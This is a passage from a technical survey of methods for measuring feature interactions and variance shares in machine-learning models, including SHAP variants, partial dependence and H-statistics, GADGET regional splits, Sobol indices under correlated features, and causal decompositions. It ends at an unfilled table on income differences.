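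Their argument for variance starts from the requirement that adding a constant to every prediction should not change the explanation. They therefore measure spread by averaging some function d of each prediction's deviation from the local mean. They require d to be continuous, zero at zero and equal for positive and negative deviations. The average of d must also add up over independent deviations. If one deviation is ±s and the other ±t, with equal probabilities, this means

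[d(s + t) + d(s − t)]/2 = d(s) + d(t).

Squares satisfy this equation, but absolute values don't, since for s = t = 1 the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. With the convention d(1) = 1, the square is the only solution. As with Gao and Zhao's axioms, the result depends mostly on additivity, so the argument will not persuade someone who has no reason to want additivity.

Gajewski and colleagues tested VARSHAP on two datasets of simulated patients in three groups. In the first, the outcome was X1 + 0.2·X2 for everyone. In the second, one group followed X1 − 0.05·X1·X2. For a patient in an unaffected group, the SHAP value of X2 was positive in the first dataset and negative in the second, although the model behaved the same near that patient. VARSHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a case, gave more stable results. In another test, with the outcome |X1 + X2|, LIME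 gave credit to an irrelevant third feature, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none.

SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction, and changing one group of patients changes that average. Gajewski and colleagues call this sensitivity to distant cases a flaw, but I think it follows from what SHAP is meant to explain. The test does show that SHAP values are a poor guide to how a prediction would change if a patient's features changed slightly.

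The benchmark results are closer. Across three datasets and several models, the best VARSHAP settings had an average rank of 3.39 among eight configurations, compared with 3.74 for the best version of SHAP. VARSHAP did especially well on conciseness, but SHAP ranked higher on three standard tests of faithfulness, which check whether high-scoring features drive the prediction.

The amount of noise also determines how much of an interaction VARSHAP can detect. Suppose the formula of the running example holds for all real feature values, and all features are +1. If the noise has a variance of 1, interactions account for 22% of the local variance. With a variance of 0.01, they account for only 0.3%, because a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. The interaction then appears only when we compare cases. X1 accounts for about 60% of the local variance when all features are +1,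 but about 6% when X2 is −1 instead.

### Whether to split interactions or report them separately

Splitting the interaction variance among the features gives each feature one number, and these numbers add up to the total variance. This is useful for ranking features or reporting how much of the variance comes from each source. It also avoids overlooking features that act only in combination. Covert and colleagues note that models using one feature at a time underestimate the importance of complementary features, while removing one feature at a time can make two highly correlated features both look unimportant. Shapley values address both problems by considering every subset of features.

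However, the equal split is a convention, and no single order of learning the features produces it. For X1·X2, where both features average zero, the feature we learn first explains none of the variance and the feature we learn second explains all of it. Each feature's Shapley effect of 0.5 is its average over the two orders.

Splitting interaction variance among features can also mislead people who want to know how features work together. Blücher and colleagues warn that scores for single features can lead to wrong conclusions in medical risk predictions for patients with several conditions. Herren and Hahn cite research showing that many professional data scientists misinterpret Shapley values. Defenders of the approach reply that users only need to choose the version that fits their problem.

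According to Fumagalli and colleagues, a pure or full interaction between two features requires the worth of only four sets, whereas an exact partial effect requires the worth of all 2^d sets of the d features. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reduced the number of calculations from d!·d to 2^d, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten features. For 20 features, 2^d is still over a million.

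For questions about interactions, I would report the second-order and total interaction indices, and add Shapley effects only if the reader also needs a ranking of features. The indices can guide decisions that a ranking cannot. For example, *Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) notes that the size of interactions can help engineers who manufacture biological drugs decide whether to study process settings jointly, one at a time or not at all.

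## Interaction measures built from partial dependence

Analysts often start by looking for interactions in plots of how a prediction changes with a feature, and several popular measures summarize these plots as numbers. If the features are independent, we can write most of these measures in terms of variance components and see which parts of an interaction each measure includes.

### Individual curves and their average

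An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the others keep their observed values. The partial dependence on that feature is the average of these curves over all cases. To compute it at a value x, one copies the data, sets the feature to x in every row and averages the model's predictions. For the partial dependence on two features, one sets both features to chosen values in every row.

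In the running example, every ICE curve for X1 is a straight line. Depending on X3, its slope is 5 or 3 when X2 = +1 and −1 or 1 when X2 = −1. The partial dependence has a slope of 2, which matches none of the curves. For X3, half the curves rise and half fall, so the partial dependence is flat even though X3 affects every prediction.

Curves that differ only in height do not indicate an interaction, but differences in height can make differences in shape hard to see. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy of subtracting from each curve its value at a reference point. Subtracting each curve's mean also works and is more convenient for calculating variances.

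With independent features, the centred partial dependence on X1 is the main effect f₁, and the centred partial dependence on X1 and X2 is f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂. The variance of the partial dependence on X1 is therefore the variance component of X1, which is 4. Averaging the variances of the ICE curves for X1 gives 9, the total index of X1 times the variance of f. Both results hold only if each value of X1 counts as often as it occurs in the data. Quantiles or random draws of the observed values roughly ensure this, whereas an evenly spaced grid gives rare values too much weight.

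### The H-statistic

If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones. Friedman and Popescu built the H-statistic on this fact. With PD for a partial dependence that averages zero, and with sums over all cases in the data, the statistic for X1 and X2 is

H²₁₂ = Σ (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / Σ PD₁₂².

A second version measures how much X1 interacts with all other features together:

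H²₁ = Σ (f − PD₁ − PD₋₁)² / Σ f².

Here f is also centred, and PD₋₁ is the partial dependence on every feature except X1. A third version tests for a three-way interaction. The table gives all three versions for a model with three independent features, where V₁, V₁₂ and so on are the variance components.

| Statistic | In variance components | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| H² for X1 and X2 | V₁₂ / (V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂) | 4/9 |
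| H² for X1 against all others | (V₁₂ + V₁₃ + V₁₂₃) / Var(f) | 0.5 |
| H² for the three-way interaction | V₁₂₃ / Var(f) | 0.1 |

The pairwise H² is the pair's second-order index divided by its closed index, here 0.4/0.9. For a single feature, H² is the total index minus the first-order index.

The three-way component does not affect the pairwise H, because averaging over X3 removes it. If the coefficient of X1·X2·X3 were 10 instead of 1, H² for X1 and X2 would still be 4/9, but their total interaction index would rise from 0.5 to 0.95. The pairwise H is therefore narrower than Friedman and Popescu's own definition of an interaction, which includes higher-order terms.

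This matters for the search they recommend, which starts with the features that interact with anything, then looks for their partners, and tests for three-way interactions only among features that share a partner. In the running example, H² for X3 against all others is 0.1, but its pairwise H is zero with both X1 and X2, so the search would find no partner for X3 and never test the three-way interaction. If a feature seems to interact with the rest of the model but with no single feature, that is a sign of a higher-order interaction.

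### Known faults of H and their remedies

The pairwise H divides by the variance of the joint partial dependence, which can be tiny. Suppose we add 0.01·X4·X5 to the running example, where X4 and X5 are also independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their joint partial dependence is all interaction, so H is 1, the highest possible value, even though the term accounts for only 0.001% of the variance. Noise in a fitted model can have the same effect. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, point out that when the joint partial dependence is nearly flat, small fluctuations in the numerator can produce a spuriously high H.

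They solve this by dropping the denominator and taking the square root of the average squared numerator. This unnormalised H is in the same units as the prediction. It is 0.01 for X4 and X5 and 2 for X1 and X2, so it ranks the two pairs correctly. Friedman and Popescu had already suggested a similar change, dividing by the overall variance, for analysts interested only in influential interactions. With independent features, that version of H² is the second-order Sobol index.

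Even without the denominator, H can be large because features are correlated, as Inglis and colleagues acknowledge. They applied the unnormalised H to a random forest that predicts how many new students enrol at 777 US colleges. The numbers of applications received, applicants accepted and full-time undergraduates stood out as interacting with one another. All three presumably grow with the size of the college, so these interactions could be partly spurious.

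H also takes a lot of computation. Each pair of features requires on the order of n² predictions for n cases, or about 100 million for 10,000 cases. Using a random sample of the cases saves time but makes H less stable.

Another difficulty is that H usually lies between 0 and 1 but has no general threshold separating strong interactions from weak ones, as Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) note in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. In one of their simulations, H was above zero even for a feature that had no influence on the outcome and no correlation with other features.

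Friedman and Popescu compare H with the values it takes when the outcome has no interactions. They fit an additive model and add its shuffled residuals to its predictions, which creates an artificial outcome without interactions. They then train the full model on this outcome, calculate H and repeat the process several times. They tested the method on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, only eight of which mattered. Three of the eight interacted jointly, and two others interacted with each other. After subtracting the average H across ten artificial datasets from the observed H, they recovered this structure among the ten features they examined.

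Correlated features cause a problem that none of these changes solves. Partial dependence combines each value of a feature with every case's values of the other features, so the model may have to predict at inputs that never occur. In an example from Herbinger and colleagues, X1 equals X3 plus a little noise, and the training data contain no cases with a low X1 and a high X3. The neural network extrapolates to such cases, and partial dependence averages these predictions with the rest. The network still explained 92% of the variance in new data, compared with 94% when the features were independent, so the problem would be hard to detect from its accuracy.

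### Variation in a feature's importance

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, use partial dependence differently. They measure the importance of a numerical feature by the standard deviation of its partial dependence, so a flat curve means low importance. Two features may interact if the importance of one changes with the value of the other. The calculation for X1 and X2 has four steps:

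1. Compute the joint partial dependence on X1 and X2.
2. At each value of X2, take the standard deviation of this function as X1 varies.
3. Take the standard deviation of the results across the values of X2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the features swapped, and average the two numbers.

In the running example, the joint partial dependence is 2·X1 + X2 + 2·X1·X2. The importance of X1 is 4 when X2 = +1 and 0 when X2 = −1, with a standard deviation of 2. The importance of X2 is 3 when X1 = +1 and 1 when X1 = −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is the average of the two standard deviations, 1.5. For X1 and X3 it is zero because, as with H, averaging removes the three-way term before the comparison.

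Greenwell and colleagues compared their measure with H in 2018 on a standard test problem with ten independent features. The outcome was

10·sin(π·X1·X2) + 20·(X3 − 0.5)² + 10·X4 + 5·X5 + noise,

so only X1 and X2 interacted. They fitted gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. H ranked the pairs X8 and X9, and X7 and X10, as the strongest interactions, although none of these four features affects the outcome. The new measure ranked X1 and X2 first.

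The likely reason is the small denominator, since the partial dependence on irrelevant features is almost flat. Greenwell and colleagues ranked raw H values from a single simulated dataset. Their result shows a fault that the unnormalised H reduces, but it is weak evidence that their measure is better in general.

Their measure can be zero even when an interaction accounts for all of the variance. One example is f = X1·X2, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 raises the prediction when X2 = +1 and lowers it by the same amount when X2 = −1. The standard deviation ignores the direction of an effect, so the measure detects only changes in the effect's size. The importance of X1 is 1 in both cases, so step 3 gives zero, as it does when the features are swapped. H is 1 for the same function.

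The measure is nonzero for some products. If both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the effect of X1 shrinks as X2 approaches zero, and the measure is 0.17, half the standard deviation of f.

### Variation among individual curves

*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. A feature's importance is the mean of its curves' standard deviations, and the spread of those standard deviations is a sign of interaction. For X1 in the running example, the four curves have standard deviations of 5, 3, 1 and 1, so the mean is 2.5 and the spread is 1.66.

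Using individual curves keeps the three-way term, so X3 has an importance of 1 when measured from its curves but 0 when measured from its partial dependence. However, the spread for X3 is zero because all its curves are equally steep. Palar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with a function in which one feature's slope is +5 or −5 depending on the sign of another.

They also suggest comparing the mean importance of the individual curves with the importance from partial dependence, and treating equality as a sign of no interaction. This rule can fail too. For f = 3·X1 + X1·X2, the curves of X1 have slopes of 4 and 2, so their mean importance is 3, the same as for the partial dependence, although the features interact. In this case the interaction shows up in the spread, which is 1.

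Variances avoid both problems. We can subtract the variance of the partial dependence from the average variance of the curves, which gives 9 − 4 = 5 for X1 and 1 − 0 = 1 for X3. This difference is the variance of the centred curves around their average, and it is zero only if all the curves have the same shape.

Even so, standard deviations are easier to read because they are in the units of the prediction. Palar and colleagues used them to study the bending moment at the base of a wind turbine's tower as a function of five inputs. Wind speed was the most important input, but the spread was larger for wind direction and wave height. These two inputs also had the strongest interaction according to the second-order Sobol indices.

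### Dividing the data into regions

Herbinger and colleagues' method, GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), starts from the variance of the centred curves around their average. When the features are independent, this variance is the numerator of H² for one feature against all others. It is 5 for both X1 and X2, and 1 for X3.

The method then looks for regions of the data where the curves are more alike. Like a decision tree, it makes one split at a time, choosing the feature and threshold that most reduce the remaining spread. Users do not have to choose fixed covariates in advance, although they can limit which features the algorithm may split on.

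To explain the effect of X1 in the running example, GADGET first splits on X2. This puts the curves with slopes of 5 and 3 in one region and those with slopes of −1 and 1 in the other. The spread within each region is 1, down from 5 before the split, a reduction of 80%. A second split on X3 removes the remaining 20%. Splitting on X3 first would have removed nothing, because the spread would be 9 in one region and 1 in the other, which still averages 5. Unlike the overall spread, the sequence of splits shows which features X1 interacts with.

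But searching one split at a time can fail. For X1·X2·X3, splitting on X2 or X3 alone doesn't help because both regions still contain curves with slopes of +1 and −1, although the two splits together would remove the whole spread.

REPID, a 2022 predecessor by Herbinger and others, is the special case of GADGET with a single feature of interest. Britton's VINE works in the reverse order, first grouping curves by shape and then looking for rules that describe the groups. Herbinger and colleagues say this approach can lead to misleading interpretations.

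### Tests of GADGET

In a simple test, the effect of X1 was +3 or −3 depending on the sign of X3. Herbinger and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 cases, and GADGET split the data at X3 = −0.003, almost exactly at the true boundary of 0. The split removed 98.6% of the spread in X1's curves.

They then made X1 and X3 increasingly correlated and repeated the experiment 30 times at each level. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always split on X3 first. At 0.9, it did so in only 70% of the neural network runs. GADGET can also use SHAP values or accumulated local effects, which measure how the prediction changes over short intervals using only cases within each interval. The first split was correct in 97% of runs with SHAP values and in all runs with accumulated local effects, which rely less on unrealistic inputs.

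SHAP values did worse when interactions involved many features, because they divide each interaction among the features in it. In a test with three- and four-way interactions, GADGET made the second level of splits in about 90% of runs with ICE curves but only 10% with SHAP values. Recalculating the SHAP values within each region raised this to 87% but required more computation.

Herbinger and colleagues first select features with a procedure called PINT, to avoid splitting on spurious interactions. PINT shuffles the outcome, retrains the model and recalculates the spread of each feature's curves, usually 100 or 200 times. A feature passes if its original spread exceeds 95% of the shuffled results. In a simulation with no effects, about 5% of features passed, as intended. In another, X1 and X2 interacted and X3 was a noisy copy of X2. PINT always excluded X3, but without PINT, GADGET sometimes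 split on it.

Shuffling the outcome removes both main effects and interactions, while Friedman and Popescu's artificial data keep the main effects. Their comparison therefore addresses more directly whether interactions exist beyond main effects, but it requires a good additive model. PINT can produce too many false positives when features depend strongly on each other and a spurious interaction is easier to learn than the true effect, so Herbinger and colleagues call it a detection procedure rather than a formal test.

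Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a model to predict high or low scores for 3,373 defendants. GADGET split the data by age and then by number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the spread. Predicted risk fell quickly with age among people with few prior crimes, but slowly among those with more than four. Differences by ethnicity and gender were larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few. An average over all defendants would partly hide these differences. These findings apply to the model they trained, which may differ from COMPAS.

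In a model of hourly bike rentals, one split between working days and other days removed 88% of the spread for hour and working day. When Herbinger and colleagues added temperature, GADGET also split on temperature, which reduced the spread for hour by a further 15%. Temperature's own spread fell by only 3%, which seems to be because the tree never split on hour and so could do little to reduce the spread in temperature's curves. Herbinger and colleagues instead concluded that interactions can be asymmetric, but a double difference is the same whichever feature one starts from.

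When a model has many features, most of the work is deciding which ones to examine. For a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues first dropped those whose curves hardly varied, leaving 30, and then used PINT to narrow these to 12. They used GADGET to divide the data into five regions, which reduced the spread for the 12 features by 67%.

### From regions to a predictive model

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses GADGET's measure of spread to build a new type of model, called a CALM. A generalized additive model has one curve per feature and no interactions. A CALM can have several curves per feature, and simple rules about the other features determine which curve applies. To fit a CALM, one trains a black-box model, finds regions for each feature separately and then fits the curves to the data. GADGET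 and two other regional methods, FD-Tree and GRANITE, instead use the same regions for several features.

Separate regions help with the bike rentals. In the CALM for a similar dataset, the curve for hour depends on whether it is a working day, and the curve for temperature depends on the hour. Temperature matters during the day but hardly at all at night, which supports the view that the earlier asymmetry came from the choice of splits.

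The accuracy of CALMs gives some idea of how much a few regions can capture. Across 24 datasets, they were never clearly worse than an additive model. With at most two levels of splits, they closed a median of 37% of the accuracy gap between additive models and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, on regression tasks and 31% on classification tasks. A third level raised these figures to 49% and 41%. A model with explicit pairwise terms was clearly more accurate than the two-level CALM on 11 datasets and clearly less accurate on one.

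Curves were easier to interpret than pairwise heatmaps in a study of 25 people, who answered 54% of questions correctly with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. However, all participants saw the two formats in the same order. The regions were only moderately stable. When the researchers refitted the models on five overlapping subsets of the data, the decision whether to split a feature's curve was the same in all five versions for 77% of the features, and the complete set of splitting features was the same for 71%.

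## Features that are correlated or cause one another

When features are correlated, the usual variance formulas can report a strong interaction in a model that has none.

### A false interaction in an additive model

Let f = X1 + X2, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The double difference is zero everywhere, so the features do not interact. The variance of f is 1 + 1 + 2·0.5 = 3, where the last term is twice the covariance of the features.

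Among cases with a given X1, the average of X2 is 0.5·X1. Therefore E[f | X1] = 1.5·X1, which has a variance of 2.25, or 75% of the total. The same holds for X2, and the two features together explain everything. The formula for the second-order index gives

S₁₂ = 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.5.

Total indices give the same result. With X2 fixed, X1 has a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so each feature has a total index of 0.75/3 = 0.25, and the inclusion-exclusion rule gives 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. Each first-order index is three times the total index, which is impossible with independent features. This happens because X1 and X2 share information, which both first-order indices count and the total indices leave out.

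The formulas give an interaction of −ρ for any correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, the analyst can at least see that something is wrong, because a share of variance can't be negative. But a correlation of −0.5 gives an interaction of +0.5, which looks just like a strong, real interaction.

The pairwise term shows where the proof for independent features breaks down:

f₁₂ = (X1 + X2) − 1.5·X1 − 1.5·X2 = −0.5·(X1 + X2).

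This "interaction" is itself an additive function. The proof relied on f₂ averaging to zero at every value of X1, but here f₂ = 1.5·X2, and its average given X1 is 0.75·X1. The terms are therefore correlated, and their variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75 add up to 5.25 instead of 3.

If the features are independent given some measured covariate, holding that covariate fixed solves the problem. Otherwise, one has to change the inputs, the terms of the decomposition, or how the variance is divided.

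### Making the features independent

The simplest fix is to draw each feature independently from its own distribution and calculate the indices for these artificial cases. For X1 + X2, each feature then accounts for half the variance and the interaction is zero. The indices keep all the properties they have when features are independent.

However, results from separate draws describe a population in which the features are unrelated. In the example, the variance of f falls from 3 to 2. Many of the artificial cases may also be unrealistic. If the correlation were 0.95, the difference between X1 and X2 would have a standard deviation of 0.32 in the data but 1.41 after separate draws. In about half of the artificial cases, the features would differ by more than three times the standard deviation of 0.32. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*,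 repeat a warning that such inputs can even be logically impossible. A model may show an interaction at these inputs that never affects a real prediction.

Another option is the Rosenblatt transform, which Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018) describe in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*. It leaves the first feature unchanged and replaces each later one with a new variable that is independent of the features before it. In the example, X2 = 0.5·X1 + 0.87·e, where e is an independent standard normal variable. The model becomes 1.5·X1 + 0.87·e, so X1 receives 75% of the variance, e receives 25%, and there is no interaction. The transform keeps the real distribution of the features.

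The drawback is that the answer depends on the order. Starting with X2 swaps the two shares, and d features have d! possible orders, or 40,320 for eight features. The order can also create or remove an interaction. For example, the model f = X2² does not use X1 at all, and there is no interaction if X2 comes first. If X1 comes first, the model becomes

0.25·X1² + 0.75·e² + 0.87·X1·e,

and the last term is an interaction that accounts for 37.5% of the variance. Such a result means little unless there is a good reason for the order.

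### Generalised decompositions and covariance shares

A generalised decomposition keeps the features' real joint distribution and changes the terms of the decomposition. Giles Hooker proposed one in 2007, building on earlier work by Charles Stone. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur extended it in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) and proved that it is unique under certain conditions.

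The terms still add up to f, but each one only has to be uncorrelated with all functions of smaller subsets of its own features. The pairwise term f₁₂ must be uncorrelated with every function of X1 alone and every function of X2 alone, while f₁ and f₂ may be correlated with each other. For X1 + X2, which has no interaction, this gives f₁ = X1, f₂ = X2 and f₁₂ = 0.

Chastaing and colleagues require that, for any split of the features into two groups, every combination of values occurs at least some fixed fraction as often as it would if the groups were independent. A hard constraint, such as one length never exceeding another, violates this condition. Correlated normal features also violate it, because some extreme combinations become arbitrarily rare relative to the independent case, although the terms for X1 + X2 are still easy to find.

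Since the terms can be correlated, their variances do not add up to the variance of f. Genyuan Li and co-authors proposed a different share for each term in 2010, which Huang and Joseph write as

Cov(f_S, f) / Var(f).

These shares always add to 1. With the generalised terms, X1 and X2 each get 1.5/3 = 0.5 and the interaction gets zero. With the usual terms, the same formula again gives 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5, so the improvement comes from the choice of terms.

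Covariance shares can be negative even when the terms are right and the interaction is real. Suppose X1 and X2 are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, X3 equals their product in 90% of cases, and

f = X3 − 0.5·X1·X2.

The variance of f is 0.45, and the covariance of the interaction term with f is −0.15, so the interaction's share of the variance is −33% and X3's is 133%. The interaction usually offsets X3's effect, which reduces the overall variance.

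*Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) divides a feature's first-order index into a part from its own variance and a part from its dependence on other features. Splitting the interaction in this example the same way gives +56% and −89%. These two numbers are more informative than their sum, but neither is an ordinary share of the total. Gao and Zhao point out that the indices no longer form a probability measure, so a Venn diagram cannot show them.

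The generalised terms were also long difficult to calculate. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) solves this problem for features with a finite number of categories, and Ferrere and colleagues have extended the solution to continuous features. For each set of features, they multiply together one polynomial per feature, each averaging zero over its feature's range, and divide the product by the features' joint density. The density cancels when the resulting function is averaged over the real distribution, so the average is zero, as the decomposition requires. The terms are weighted sums of these functions, and the weights can be estimated by least squares.

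This solution requires bounded features and a density that never comes close to zero. Ferrere and colleagues leave some statistical questions open, including how many functions to use, how errors in the estimated densities affect the results, and how quickly the estimates converge.

### Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects

Shapley effects don't require decomposing f. They average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be learned, which works whether or not the features are independent. They are never negative and still add up to 1. For X1 + X2, each feature explains 75% of the variance if it is learned first and 25% if it is learned second, so each has a Shapley effect of 0.5.

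A Shapley effect combines a feature's interactions and its correlations with other features in one number, as Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. The effects are 0.5 and 0.5 both for X1 + X2 with correlated features and for X1·X2 with independent ones, although the first has no interaction and the second consists only of interaction. The Shapley-Owen interaction index does not separate the two either, because for two features it equals the second-order formula and gives −0.5 for X1 + X2.

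Shapley effects can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If f = X1, and X2 is correlated with X1, then learning X2 first explains ρ² of the variance and learning it second explains none. The Shapley effect of X2 is the average of the two, ρ²/2, or about 40% at a correlation of 0.9. Researchers call this "Shapley's joke". It would mislead someone auditing the model, but someone deciding which quantity to measure may well value X2 as a substitute for X1.

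Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, propose a measure that gives such features nothing. It also averages over orders, but the orders have unequal weights based on the total indices of the sets of features. For two features, the formula is simply

PME₁ = T₁ / (T₁ + T₂).

A feature that the model does not use has a total index of zero, so its proportional marginal effect (PME) is also zero. For f = X1 + X1·X2 with standard normal features, the Shapley effect of X1 falls from 75% without correlation towards 50% as the correlation approaches 1, while its PME stays at 67%.

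PMEs tend to separate correlated features more sharply than Shapley effects do. Herin and colleagues used 2,000 runs of a robot arm model with eight inputs, many of them strongly correlated. The length of the first segment had a Shapley effect of 35% and a PME of 48%. Herin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are limited. Unlike Shapley effects, PMEs do not split interactions equally when features are independent, and neither method measures interactions separately.

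The table compares the methods for two models, both with a correlation of 0.5 between the features. In the second model, X2 is unused.

| Method | f = X1 + X2: X1, X2, interaction | f = X1: X1, X2, interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formulas | 0.75, 0.75, −0.5 | 1, 0.25, −0.25 |
| Separate draws | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rosenblatt transform, X1 first | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rosenblatt transform, X2 first | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
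| Generalised terms with covariance shares | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shapley effects | 0.5, 0.5, not measured | 0.875, 0.125, not measured |
| Proportional marginal effects | 0.5, 0.5, not measured | 1, 0, not measured |

Recent work has not settled on one method. In *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) note that Shapley effects mix interaction with dependence and give credit to unused features. They still use them to study system failures with many correlated inputs, because the effects are easy to read as percentages. Shapley effects are reasonable for ranking causes of failure, but separate draws and generalised decompositions are better suited to measuring interactions in a model, since both give zero interaction for an additive model.

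### A causal graph of the features

Gao and Zhao argue that a good explanation must take into account why features are related. They give the example of two identical videos on an online platform, one of which is an unauthorised copy. No one could separate the two videos' contributions using the data alone, and Shapley effects would split the credit equally between them. Anyone who knows which video is the copy would give all the credit to the original.

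Their method applies the usual variance decomposition to the independent sources of randomness behind the features:

1. Draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows must not form a loop.
2. Write each feature as a function of its direct causes and its own noise, which stands for everything else that influences it. The noises must be independent of one another. A feature without causes in the graph is its own noise.
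3. Substitute these functions into the model until the output depends only on the noises.
4. Calculate the total indices and interactions of the noises in the usual way.

Redrawing the noise of X1 changes X1 and every feature that X1 influences. Because the noises are independent, the shares cannot be negative, and the inclusion-exclusion rule and Venn diagrams still apply. If the outcome is random, its own noise gets a share too.

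In the example of X1 + X2, suppose X1 causes X2 through X2 = 0.5·X1 + 0.87·e. X1 then explains 75% of the variance and X2 explains 25%, as in the Rosenblatt transform with X1 first. The causal graph provides a reason to put X1 first, which the transform alone does not.

The causal graph matters even when the features are statistically independent. Gao and Zhao consider the model f = X1·X2 under three causal graphs, where E1 and E2 are independent noise terms that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability.

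| Causal graph | Features | Output in terms of noises | Total for X1 | Total for X2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither causes the other | X1 = E1, X2 = E2 | E1·E2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 causes X2 | X1 = E1, X2 = X1·E2 | E2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 causes X1 | X2 = E2, X1 = X2·E1 | E1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the output is E1·E1·E2, which equals E2 because E1² is always 1. Switching X1 also switches X2, so the product stays the same. In all three rows, X1 and X2 are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the three graphs produce the same data.

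The running example changes in a similar way. If X1 causes X2 through X2 = X1·E2, the model becomes

f = 2·X1 + 2·E2 + X1·E2 + E2·X3.

The variance is still 10, but the total interaction index of X1 and X2 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and that of X1 and X3 falls from 0.1 to 0. The former interaction term 2·X1·X2 is now a main effect of X2's noise.

The causal measure therefore quantifies something different from the double difference of the model. It can show an interaction with a feature that the model does not use, as in the example of X2². Someone auditing how a lender's model combines its inputs should redraw the inputs themselves. The causal graph is useful for studying how the causes of those inputs, such as a person's background and education, combine to produce the prediction.

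One advantage of the causal approach is that its results depend less on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose X1 and X3 are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X2 = X1·X3. An outcome equal to X2 can then be written as either X2 or X1·X3. The total index of X1 is 0 if we analyse X1 and X2, but 1 if we analyse X1 and X3. Gao and Zhao prove that adding intermediate steps to a graph does not change the explainability of a set of features that includes all its own causes.

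The graph has to come from outside knowledge, and people with different causal beliefs will get different answers. If two features share an unmeasured cause, their noise terms are not independent. Gao and Zhao suggest treating such features as a single factor, but then the interaction between them can't be measured.

### Why data cannot settle the answer

Even if everyone agrees on the graph, data generally cannot determine the shares. In another of Gao and Zhao's examples, X1 causes X2 and the outcome simply equals X2. X1 and the noise E2 are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are two possible models of how X1 influences X2:

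- Model 1: X2 = X1 + X1·E2
- Model 2: X2 = X1 + E2

The table shows what X2 would be for each value of the noise.

| | X2 if X1 = −1 | X2 if X1 = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1, E2 = +1** | −2 | 2 |
| **Model 1, E2 = −1** | 0 | 0 |
| **Model 2, E2 = +1** | 0 | 2 |
| **Model 2, E2 = −1** | −2 | 0 |

In both models, X2 is equally likely to be −2 or 0 when X1 = −1, and equally likely to be 0 or 2 when X1 = +1, so the data are identical. But switching X1 changes X2 by 4 in some cases and not at all in others in Model 1, whereas it always changes X2 by 2 in Model 2. In Model 1, X1 explains all of the variance, and the interaction between X1 and the noise of X2 accounts for half of it. In Model 2, X1 explains half of the variance and the interaction is zero.

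A randomised experiment would not resolve the uncertainty about how X1 produces X2, because we observe each case's outcome under only one value of X1. Querying the black-box model would not resolve it either, because the model's output is just X2.

Gao and Zhao deal with this by assuming comonotonicity, which means that changing a variable's causes never reverses the ranking of cases on that variable. For example, if one person would earn more than another when both have a high-school education, that person would not earn less when both have a degree. Model 1 violates this assumption, but Model 2 satisfies it because the case with E2 = +1 has the higher X2 at both values of X1. More generally, the assumption holds whenever the noise is added to the effect of the causes.

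If comonotonicity holds and the graph is known, the joint distribution of the data determines all the shares. However, comonotonicity cannot be verified from the data. If it is false, the total explainability calculated under it is still a valid lower bound for many sets of features, including any single feature. Interactions have no such general guarantee, so the interaction results depend more on the assumption than the totals do.

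### Explaining differences in income

Gao and Zhao used this method in the income study mentioned earlier, which covers 36,566 adults aged 25 or over from 1994 and a random sample of 50,000 records from 2018. In their graph, sex and race can influence education, and all three can influence income.

They used boosted trees to estimate 50 quantiles of education for each combination of sex and race, and 50 quantiles of log income for each combination of sex, race and education. Under comonotonicity, a person keeps the same quantile when the causes change, so it is possible to simulate, for example, what a woman's education and income would be if she were a man. They compared 1,000 simulated people before and after redrawing the noises and calculated the interactions by inclusion-exclusion.

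Zhao gives the results for three of the eight age groups, as percentages of the variance in log income. The last column shows the interaction divided by the figure for sex.

| Age and year | Race | Sex | Education | Sex-by-education interaction | Interaction as share of sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
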